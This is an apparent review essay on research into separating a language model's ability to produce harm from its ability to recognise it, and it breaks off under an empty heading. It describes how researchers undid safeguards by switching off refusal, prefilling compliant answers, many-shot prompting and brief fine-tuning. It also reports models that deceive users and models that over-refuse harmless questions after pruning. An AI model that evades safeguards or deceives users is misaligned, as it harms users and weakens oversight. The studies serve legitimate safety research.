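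Suppression left half of R1's deception in place. It seemed to work well on QwQ, but many of the remaining suspicious answers kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. One called the user's intuition "*so close* to the truth". Two other suppression methods did worse. One increased QwQ's deception, and the other made both models produce nonsense.

Training the models to copy neutral answers almost eliminated deception, but the models also began to ignore their instructions. They gave away surprises they were supposed to keep secret. When told never to use commas, QwQ obeyed only 20% of the time, down from 100%. Its written reasoning mentioned the user in 34% of the pressured cases, down from 99.8%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The neutral answers came from a setting without pressure, so the training taught the models to reason as if the pressure weren't there.

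This resembles lost recognition, at least in what the models wrote. Common tests would not have detected it, because deception had almost disappeared and scores on mathematics and general knowledge had barely changed. Both parts of PACT were needed to avoid this. The models kept only 9 and 6 of the 30 secrets without the training on harmless instructions, and their reasoning often did not mention the user when the passage about the pressure was left out.

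PACT still made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. R1 accepted a correct suggestion 52.8% of the time, down from 88.9%. Most of the drop came on questions the model couldn't answer alone, where it had no way to tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Some of that reluctance is reasonable, but it shows that even training on matched pairs can make a model less willing to agree in general, as well as better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

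The deception was also easy to restore. After ten training steps on deceptive answers to new questions, the share of answers that an automatic check flagged as deceptive rose from 2.9% to 71.8% for QwQ and from 6.8% to 77.7% for R1. Before any treatment the rates had been 71.1% and 63.1%, so QwQ returned to about its original rate and R1 rose clearly above its own. PACT had taught the models to handle pressure better, but it had only masked their tendency to deceive. Tang and Khanna made the neutral-answer method withstand this attack by simulating the attack during training, but the protection failed on QwQ after 25 steps and made the context blindness worse.

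### When the judgement fails

Sceptics object that discrimination training may only teach a model to recognise suspicious words. A developer's examples of harmful requests probably share a vocabulary, so a model could easily score well by refusing any request that contains it. Earlier evidence supports the objection. OpenAI's o3 refused a blunt question about fireworks but answered a neutral version, and o4-mini chose a harmful tool much more often when the tool's name sounded innocent. The refusals of harmless biology prompts are also consistent with a model reacting more to a prompt's subject than to its purpose.

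Matched pairs make this shortcut less useful, but a model may still learn a more complicated one that works for all the pairs in the training data. A better check is to test the trained model with different wording, languages and kinds of harm. Kutasov's broader audit does this, and it is the main reason to take the results of training on advice seriously.

The other objection is that the knowledge stays in the model. Discrimination training tries to raise *r*, the chance that the model refuses a harmful request, without making it refuse more harmless ones. It leaves *q*, the quality of the help, mostly unchanged. Maini's models stayed much safer than usual after training on mathematics, but an attacker with the weights could train them on harmful answers instead. Ten training steps were enough to undo PACT. Teaching an open-weight model to recognise harmful requests is therefore a poor substitute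 for keeping detailed knowledge of weapons out of it.

A developer can both filter out specialised facts that few users need and train the model to judge everything else. Rathi and Radford found that models can learn to refuse questions on subjects they know little about, so filtering need not prevent this training. Filtering would still limit what the model could explain about the missing subject.

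A model also can't tell some harmful requests from harmless ones by their content. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may send the same question about a virus. If the model has only that question to go on, it must give both people the same score, however well it is trained. The developer then has to find out who is asking, refuse both, or accept that the model will sometimes help an attacker.

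## Whether producing harm and recognising it use the same parts of a model

The forum would ideally have a moderator that recognises abuse but can't write it. A developer could build one if writing an insult and recognising one rely on different weights, but if they rely on the same weights, suppressing the first ability will damage the second. Researchers have begun to test this by deliberately damaging models and checking which abilities remain.

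### What damage can reveal

The method comes from the study of brain injuries. Patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while those with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. Either finding alone would be weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because one task might be harder and so suffer first from any injury. Together they form a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, researchers infer from this pattern that the two brain areas are relatively independent in function.

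*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof of what the pattern rules out. Suppose a single resource *p* determines performance on both tasks, and more of it never makes either worse:

speaking = *f*(*p*)

understanding = *g*(*p*)

A single resource *p* can't explain the results, because a patient who speaks worse than another but understands better would need to have both less *p* and more *p* than the other patient.

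*Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature showing that double dissociations can appear even in artificial networks that spread their processing widely. Language models are networks of this kind, so a double dissociation in one doesn't prove that each ability has its own separate part of the model.

Several groups have applied the lesion method to language models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) describes setting random shares of one component's weights to zero and testing the model's language. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) argues that language models read and write with one entangled code, which would make it hard to remove one ability alone. It also reports damaging components one at a time to compare the effects on comprehension and production, but two of the resulting statistics were withdrawn, one because it had no fixed scale and the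 other because it came from a term that both scores shared. Such mistakes are easy to make when comparing damage to two abilities that have different tests.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

The most detailed test on harmful text comes from Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They worked mainly with three models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. They switched off each model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and scored every weight by how much it contributed to those answers:

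score = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

Here *W* is the weight, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the model finds the harmful answer improbable. The second factor measures how much *L* changes when *W* changes a little. If a weight is 0.5 and the second factor is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Setting that weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support harmful answers, and weights with positive scores suppress them.

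Many of the supporting weights also affect ordinary answers, so the team scored all the weights again on 412 harmless instructions with their answers to find which to spare. This time they ignored the sign of each score, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary answers in either direction should be kept. They then pruned (set to zero) the weights that ranked near the top for harmful answers but not for harmless ones. In the Llama model, the cutoffs were the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers and the top 0.07% for harmless ones. Across the models, pruning removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

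A model that refuses everything would pass an ordinary safety test, so the researchers attacked the pruned models. They switched off refusal, wrote the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue, or did both. With both, and on held-back requests from the same collection, pruning could cut the harmfulness score by 82% in the Llama model and by 95% and 91% in the Qwen models, at a cost of no more than five points of accuracy on trivia questions. (The score is a version of the rubric described earlier, running from 0 to 1.)

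The effect was weaker on a different set of requests. Under the same double attack, the Llama model's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, so the largest of the three models could still give a good deal of harmful help. Orgad and colleagues aimed to show that the abilities can be separated and did not look for the settings that would reduce harm most.

The choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights, matched for size and position, had almost no effect. Removing the next weights in the ranking reduced harmfulness, but by less. The pruned models kept most of their general ability. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% for Llama and from 69% to 65% for the smaller Qwen model. The largest losses were in following instructions.

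Pruning the weights linked to one kind of harm also reduced other kinds. For example, when the team removed weights it had identified using malware requests, the model produced substantially less hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The team had excluded requests that fit both categories being compared, such as malware that steals personal data. The weights for different harms overlapped considerably with one another but hardly at all with the weights for trivia. A developer might therefore be able to suppress several kinds of harmful writing using examples of only one, although it would be hard to predict exactly how far the effect would reach.

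### What the pruned models could still recognise

The team then compared four abilities: writing harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm by answering yes or no. For detection, each harmful request had a harmless counterpart. The table gives the results for two of the models. When pruned models refused too often for the test to work, the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer. They measured refusal rates in separate tests without this help.

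| Measure | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen 14B: before | Qwen 14B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
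| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Yes-or-no questions refused | 2% | 18% | 0% | 91% |

Pruning reduced the models' ability to recognise harm much less than their ability to produce it. The pruned Llama model still labelled every harmful request as harmful. The Qwen model labelled 90% of them as harmful and did not label the other 10% either way. This is good evidence against the strong claim that a model needs an intact ability to write harmful text in order to recognise it.

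However, Llama called almost a third of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%, which would make it a poor forum moderator. In signal detection terms, the change looks more like a lower threshold than a smaller separation, because the model didn't start missing harmful requests.

The refusals would cause even more trouble. Unless the researchers supplied the opening words of its answer, the pruned Qwen model refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions and almost every request for an explanation. Pruning had left its ability to recognise harm mostly intact but hidden it behind refusals, and the forum needs that ability. The developer of a moderation service could supply the opening words automatically, but an ordinary chatbot user would see only the refusal.

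The tests also didn't cover everything a moderator does. The request for an explanation stated that the text was harmful, so a good answer doesn't show that the model could have worked this out itself. The harmful requests were also blunt, such as "how to build a bomb", whereas forum moderators have to deal with sarcasm, quotation and coded insults.

### Running the test in reverse

To show a double dissociation, Orgad and colleagues also had to remove the other abilities and check whether harmful writing survived. They report one between writing harmful answers and *refusing*. Removing the weights behind refusal cut Llama's refusals from 85% to 6% and Qwen's from 100% to 4%, and both models still wrote harmful answers fluently.

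Recognising harm is different from refusing a request, and the evidence on recognition is less clear. After the team removed weights that supported detection in the Qwen model, the model called every harmful request harmless. Yet it could still explain what was wrong with the requests, scoring 4.5 out of 5, so it may have become prone to answering "no" when asked whether a request was harmful, while still being able to tell the difference. The harmfulness of its answers fell from 0.17 to 0.07, but this is hard to interpret because the starting level was so low. In the Llama model, the team could not remove detection without also ruining trivia accuracy and coherence.

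Removing the weights behind explanation made Qwen's explanations worse, falling from 5.0 to 3.7, but made its harmful answers more harmful. Llama lost the ability both to explain harm and to produce it, and wrote mostly incoherent text on harmful subjects, although it answered trivia questions as well as before. Qwen's result suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate, while Llama's suggests that they share something important. A clean double dissociation therefore has some support in Qwen and little in Llama.

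Removing refusal also damaged recognition. Llama began to call 39% of harmless requests harmful, and Qwen recognised only 63% of harmful ones. A method that removed about 2,600 times as many weights left Qwen giving confident but absurd explanations. It objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates, and to one about hacking a government database because of supposed spelling mistakes. Developers who worry that suppressing harmful writing will damage recognition should probably worry at least as much about weakening refusal.

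The sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped, with any two sharing at most 3.3% of the weights in either set. But removing one set could still affect another ability, so the sets can't include every weight the abilities use. The abilities also differed in how widely they were spread. Removing refusal weights from five to seven neighbouring layers had the same effect as removing them throughout the network. Removing harmful-writing weights from half the layers was not enough in either Qwen model, whichever half was chosen. Refusal seems to be controlled at one point in the network, while harmful writing seems to depend on small contributions from many places.

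### Why safety training increases the separation

Pretraining alone does little to make a model treat instructions for a weapon differently from instructions for a bookcase. Safety training rewards different responses to the two, so some part of the network has to start processing them differently. Orgad and colleagues think that, as a result, harmful answers come to depend on a smaller and more separate set of weights, an effect they call mechanistic compression.

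The Llama results fit this account. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most five points, pruning reduced the pretrained model's harmfulness by 47.5% and the safety-trained version's by 92.2%. The team also followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through successive stages of training. The next table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than ten points. In every case, the researchers supplied the start of a compliant answer.

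| Stage of training | Refusal left on | Refusal switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Copying good answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After the model had learned to copy good answers, pruning seemed to work well, but mostly because it made the model refuse more. Most of the benefit disappeared when refusal was switched off, whereas after DPO it largely remained. Safety training may therefore first teach the model to refuse, and only later separate the parts that produce harmful content from the rest of the model.

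Extra training of any kind could produce the same pattern. A Mistral model that had learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training provides some evidence against this, since it showed a reduction of only 39.7% under the harder test. But Mistral differs from Olmo in many other ways, and nobody has yet run a controlled experiment that varies only the safety training. The separation also grew with model size. The team could not separate harmful writing from general ability in the smallest Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but with significant drawbacks.

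### What pruning left behind

Orgad and colleagues largely restored the pruned models' harmful writing by training them on just 30 harmful requests with answers. Thirty examples could hardly teach a model about malware, fraud and weapons, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. But some of the restored answers had little content. Asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the original Llama model listed features, while the pruned and retrained one described the tool in a single sentence. The automatic harmfulness scores were 0.95 for the original and 0.81 for the retrained model, so the standard measure reflected little of the difference.

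By the definitions used here, this is closer to masking than to removal. The pruned weights may have been part of something like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in their toy models. Examples in the prompt also weakened the effect of pruning in the Llama model. When the researchers placed 256 invented exchanges before a harmful request, the pruned model's score rose from almost zero to 0.24, compared with 0.43 for the original. The pruned Qwen models stayed close to zero.

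Pruning also made the models more likely to refuse or apologise when asked about harmless subjects close to forbidden ones. Orgad and colleagues wrote ordinary questions about personal finance, a field in which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of the questions before pruning and 70.1% after. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one apologised first 73% of the time and the larger one 46%. Neither had apologised before pruning. General benchmarks barely detected the problem because they contain few questions of this kind.

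The researchers also tried the same method on factual knowledge, using trivia questions in place of harmful requests. Accuracy on the questions and the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion, so they could not isolate the facts. This control makes their main result more convincing, since it shows that the method can't separate every ability from the rest. It also means their success with harmful writing gives little reason to expect the same for dangerous facts.

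### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the separation in activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. They had noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often when those formatting tokens were missing.

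Most harmful requests lead to refusals, so the informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered. At the end of the request, their activations were like those of other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting that follows the request, they were like those of harmless requests that the model answered. The model seemed to represent harm before determining its response. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction, and a similar calculation at the end of the formatting gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions, so they are almost at right angles.

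Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse, so the team needed a test in which the two pushes would have different effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Its answer was "No". A push along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but a push along the refusal direction did not change it.

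The second result is weaker than it looks, because the refusal direction may only make words like "No" more likely. When the user wanted to make a bomb, pushing the model along it changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction may produce words of refusal more than a decision to decline. The harmfulness result doesn't have this problem, because a push that normally leads to refusal produced a "yes" here, which makes sense if the push changed the model's judgement of the request.

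Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of whether a request is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some models still label harmful prompts correctly after losing much of their tendency to refuse them. A developer could use this internal judgement to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues report that such a detector was 75% accurate on one model and one kind of disguised request, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier.

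This work separates recognising harm from refusing it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) address production more directly by also examining activations while models were writing. Disguised requests sometimes kept a model from registering harm before it answered, but the harmfulness signal reappeared as it wrote the harmful text, though more weakly for requests disguised as code. So a model can apparently recognise harm while producing it.

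Chua and colleagues found that the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on depth. In a Llama model, the two were closely aligned in the middle layers and nearly at right angles in the late layers. Five families of models showed the same general structure. A developer who edits the middle layers could therefore change both directions at once. The team derived the prompt directions from 300 harmful requests and 300 ordinary ones from a different collection, so the directions may partly reflect subject and style rather than a judgement about harm.

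### The search for a safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. The researchers looked for a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions, that held only a model's safety training. If one existed, a developer could protect it while customers trained the model further. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

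One research team compared a model's weights before and after safety training and found the main directions of the change. They then trained the safe model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the gain in mathematics than keeping random directions did, but also more of the harmfulness. Any change along the main directions seemed to have a large effect. In another experiment, the team trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, and when they removed the part of the change along those directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

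The researchers also measured directly how much two sets of directions had in common:

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the directions in one set and those in the other) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap measure is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. Safety training and harmful training did not overlap more with each other than with training on mathematics. They should have if safety had its own subspace, since both change how safe the model is. By the same measure, the activations for two collections of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to those for mathematics problems.

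These results conflict less with the others than the title suggests. Ponkshe and colleagues show that harmful and harmless prompts use much the same main directions. They also conclude that safety isn't linearly separable in language models, but their overlap measure can't establish this. If all the harmful requests were at one end of a line and all the harmless ones at the other, the two groups' overlap would be 1, yet a linear probe could separate them perfectly. The work on harmfulness directions also contradicts their conclusion.

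The pruning study also targeted a much smaller set of changes, as Orgad and colleagues removed scattered individual weights after excluding those that mattered most for ordinary work. Ponkshe and colleagues examined broad directions that accounted for much of a training change, and such an analysis could easily miss a few tens of thousands of weights. Model size may explain some of the difference too, since Orgad's team also had trouble separating harmful writing from general ability in small models.

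The papers do disagree about how much useful ability is lost when harm is removed. Ponkshe and colleagues expect methods that filter out whole directions to reduce useful ability about as much as they reduce harm, whereas pruning lowered the larger models' scores on general tests by only a few points. But those tests didn't detect most of the new refusals about personal finance, and they don't measure false alarms about harmless requests. A forum moderator has to distinguish harmful content from harmless content, so pruning could impair a model in that role much more than the general scores suggest.

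## Whether the answer differs for knowledge and for tendencies

Orgad and colleagues could remove much of a model's harmful writing by pruning, but they could not isolate a set of facts that way. Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. O'Brien's models, trained without biology text, still lacked that knowledge after a great deal of retraining, whereas Maini and Li found that leaving out toxic text sometimes made models easier to steer into harmful behaviour. A developer may therefore need to know whether a harm depends mainly on a model's knowledge or on its tendencies.

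### Facts that few documents contain

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts because only a small share of documents contain them. Writing an insult or going along with a request takes no precise knowledge. A model can learn the words from ordinary text and the habit of answering from any collection of questions and answers, so there is no small set of documents to delete. If this explanation is right, Maini and Li's claim that models sometimes have to understand harm to avoid it holds only for tendencies.

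Other evidence suggests that tendencies can come from unexpected training data. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code. A filter for malicious advice would probably have let that code through.

O'Brien's team also re-tested two of Maini's models, each with 1.7 billion parameters. Both were trained to follow instructions, but one was pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The team attacked them in several ways and had GPT-4o grade their answers to 250 harmful requests. The attack that trained the models on 3,900 harmful answers worked almost as well on the filtered model as on the unfiltered one. When the team instead put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. Circuit breaking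 protected both models.

These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The re-tested models were a quarter of the size of the biology models, and their training data was filtered differently. The attacks also only had to teach the models to comply, whereas attackers in the biology experiments had to teach them facts. A fairer test would filter one body of text and then measure both what the model knows and what it is inclined to do. O'Brien and colleagues only "speculate" that the distinction between knowledge and tendencies explains the conflicting results.

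### Filtering words instead of documents

The most detailed evidence on knowledge comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to lack medical knowledge but keep biological knowledge. They chose medicine because models this small learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference.

Medical text is hard to filter out by removing whole documents. Only about 23% of the documents in one collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens, so removing every document with medical text would have discarded most of the collection. Even in the documents that a document filter did remove, only about half the tokens were medical.

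To label single tokens, the researchers ran text through an existing model and used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features that respond to medicine. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This labels a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining text.

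They then tried two kinds of token filtering. Masking keeps the medical tokens in the new model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also skips that training, and it replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model never receives it.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation that would make an unfiltered model equally good at predicting medical text

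For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. Computation in these experiments rose roughly with the square of model size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million parameters, and the one trained with document filtering did about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million.

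The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. In open-ended answers to health questions, the token-filtered models did at least ten times worse on correctness, while document filtering had a milder effect. The models still answered these questions, and one attributed botulism, a form of poisoning by bacterial toxins, to bullying and social media. A model that lacks medical knowledge can be dangerous to a sick person unless it also learns to decline.

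Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. Moonshot removed its security data even later, during further training of a finished model, which may be one reason the removal had so little effect.

### How much retraining it takes

Rathi and Radford separately tested how hard the filter is to undo, which the 7,000-fold figure does not measure. They trained their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and compared them with a model treated with RMU, the standard unlearning method. At the largest size, the model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, the masked model three times as much, and the document-filtered model only one and a half times as much.

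*DETER* repeated the comparison at one billion parameters and found a smaller advantage for token removal, which took about 2.2 times as much retraining to undo as document filtering. Undoing document filtering took only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, and undoing token removal took about 230,000. DETER's own method filters the unwanted text and also trains against it, but 2.1 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, were enough to undo it.

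A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, too little to teach a model much medicine. The retraining probably restored mainly the vocabulary and style of medical papers, since both experiments measured how well a model predicts such papers. O'Brien's team tested factual knowledge instead, and after retraining on 300 million tokens their filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Filtered knowledge can therefore seem easy or hard to restore depending on the test. The factual test is more relevant to weapons, because making one depends more on facts than on style.

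But the computation is cheap either way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts one run of the attack on O'Brien's models at about $50, for someone who already has suitable documents. The paper's own experiments removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, with a greater effect on larger models, and barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Training the largest model on the missing sequences restored its performance for about $80.

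The damage was also uneven across virus families. When the largest filtered model predicted the effects of mutations, most of its losses were on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while its predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. Either the filtered model inferred the effects from other proteins, or the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza. Knowledge that a model can infer from related examples doesn't fit O'Brien's description of facts that only a few documents contain.

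### Recognising a subject the model has never studied

Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text. The small token-filtered models were worse at this than the unfiltered ones, but the gap closed as the models grew.

In the refusal training described earlier, token removal helped the model decline health questions, but the masked model declined them slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model had refused too many ordinary requests. It did so less often when the researchers taught the models to output a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, so the form of the answer was partly responsible.

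Distinctions within medicine were harder, at least for the smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. The token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The document-filtered model did better than the token-filtered ones, perhaps because it had still read medical phrases scattered through other documents. So token filtering, which worked best for getting a model to decline a whole subject, also did the most damage to its ability to make distinctions within that subject. This ability may improve with size, as the ability to recognise medicine did, but the researchers did not test larger models on this task.

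Neurology and infectious disease are much easier to tell apart than a dangerous question and a harmless one about the same virus. A model that can't separate the two fields is unlikely to decline only the dangerous question, even if it can learn to decline both questions.

### A biology assistant

Suppose a university wants an assistant for its virology students. One student asks how vaccine makers weaken a virus, and someone else asks how to reverse the weakening. The questions use mostly the same words, and a good answer to one contains part of the answer to the other.

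If the developer has filtered virology out of the training data, the assistant can't answer either question well. With refusal training it can decline both, which is safe but doesn't help the student. The student might then paste in a paper. O'Brien's filtered models used supplied text well, so the assistant could probably answer from the paper, and it could do the same for the other person. It would then be helping with the dangerous question without the background to see what is wrong with it.

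The developer could instead keep the knowledge and train the assistant to judge. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tested a way to do this on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They continued a model's pretraining on biology papers with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse when it was absent. The developer never uses the marker in the public service, and a user who typed it got slightly more refusals. Someone with the weights could remove this protection, so the method is meant only for closed models.

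The researchers compared this with plain refusal training on the same questions. In a multiple-choice test, the plainly trained model refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, and the model trained with the marker refused 33. The table shows the results when the models wrote their own answers. The hazardous questions come from WMDP-Bio, the proxy test that O'Brien's team used, and "usable detail" means that at least one of three AI graders found specifics such as procedures or quantities in the answer.

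| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Plain refusal | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Marker | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |

For a student, the marker method is clearly better than plain refusal training, but it also reveals usable detail about twice as often. If 10 of every 1,000 questions are hazardous and the rest are ordinary virology, switching from plain refusal to the marker avoids about 180 needless refusals per 1,000 questions and adds about one dangerous answer per 3,000. The switch is worth making if one dangerous answer does less harm than about 530 needless refusals. When the answer could really help someone build a weapon, it probably does more harm than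 that.

Lee, Han and Yun argue that the model's refusals are more precise because it knows the hazardous answers. The refusal rates in the table support this less than they first seem to. In signal detection terms, the separation between hazardous and harmless questions is about 1.7 for both methods. The main effect of training with the marker may therefore be a higher threshold for refusing, which the developer could perhaps have achieved more simply.

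They also ran an experiment on this point, training 24 versions of the model in which between 30% and 100% of the hazardous answers were correct. Versions that knew more of the hazardous material refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. But they defined selectivity as

selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

and this can rise when a model simply becomes less cautious. By this measure, the models in the table score 0.49 for plain refusal and 0.66 for the marker, although their separation is nearly the same. The experiment is suggestive, and it agrees with Rathi and Radford's result on neighbouring medical fields, but it doesn't settle whether a model must know the dangerous answers to refuse well.

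The university's developer could keep ordinary virology and filter out only a narrow set of facts about making viruses more dangerous. Token filtering makes this more practical. The assistant would then know enough to discuss vaccines made from weakened viruses, and so might recognise a request to reverse the weakening, even without knowing how to do it. This version would be the most useful to test because it is the one a real developer would want.

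### Harms that need both

Many serious harms depend on both knowledge and inclination. A cyberattack requires knowledge of particular flaws and general programming skill. That skill probably explains much of the Kimi model's progress at hacking. Lee, Han and Yun also tried their marker on cybersecurity questions, where it again preserved more ordinary ability than the other methods did when the same level of hazardous knowledge remained. Because this test only covered answering questions, it provides little evidence about an agent that attacks a network.

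Manipulation seems a poor target for filtering, because persuasion draws on ordinary language and an everyday understanding of people. There is little direct evidence. Rathi and Radford mention disinformation campaigns as something a model should be unable to help with, but they tested only medicine.

The evidence on deception and power-seeking is better, and it complicates O'Brien's explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining data. For another, they kept all the data and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a temptation and behaved well. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one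 of which was deceptive, power-seeking or otherwise misaligned.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices: scenarios like the added documents | Misaligned choices: other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce a tendency here, so it is too strong to claim that it can't. But adding good examples worked much better and required no filtering. The added documents often show an AI considering the wrong action before rejecting it, so the model trained on them was exposed to the harm as well as to ways of avoiding it. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on invented documents about AIs behaving badly. After ordinary safety training, it chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, much as Li's models benefited from training on 4chan data.

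These are modest tests. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model may have scored 45% partly because it had no strong inclination either way. Choosing between two written options is also very different from deceiving someone over a long task, which models of this size can't do well. And the team trained each model only once.

Still, the results suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how widely the training data supports a behaviour, whether that behaviour reflects knowledge or a tendency. Ideas about how an AI behaves come largely from text about AI, which a filter can find, while rudeness and programming skill come from almost everywhere. This would explain why filtering had some effect on misaligned choices but little on hacking. The division between knowledge and tendency would predict neither result.

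Deception also depends partly on knowledge. A model that wants to avoid getting caught would benefit from knowing how developers monitor its reasoning or set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Rathi and Radford, and Tice and colleagues, suggest that developers might filter some of this material out of training data. Neither team tested whether that would make a model worse at evading oversight. A model that has never read about these methods may also be worse at helping researchers catch another model's deception.

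## Suppressing what a model says about minds and about its own conduct

Developers sometimes want a model to stop saying things that require no dangerous knowledge. Many discourage their chatbots from claiming to be conscious, for example. They hope that only the statement will disappear. But the training might also change related judgements that the developer wanted to keep, or it might leave what the statement described unchanged and only hide it from people who relied on the statement as evidence. Research on what models say about minds bears mainly on the first risk, and an accident during a training run at Google bears on the second.

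### Why developers discourage claims of consciousness

A chatbot that says it has feelings can mislead the person talking to it. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, warn that such claims may reinforce delusions in susceptible users. The claims can also lead people to trust a chatbot too much or make them easier to manipulate. These concerns apply whether or not any model is conscious, a question the researchers do not try to settle.

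This training could damage theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour by working out what someone believes, wants or feels. In one test question, a can of soup has broken glass inside, and Sarah puts it in her shopping basket. A model should predict that she'll pay for the soup, because she doesn't know about the glass. A forum moderator needs this ability too, because whether a post is a joke or a threat can depend on what its writer expected readers to think.

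In people, theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself, and many psychologists think seeing minds in animals and objects draws on the same ability. If language models work similarly, training them to deny having minds could make them worse at understanding their users.

### Switching off the refusals

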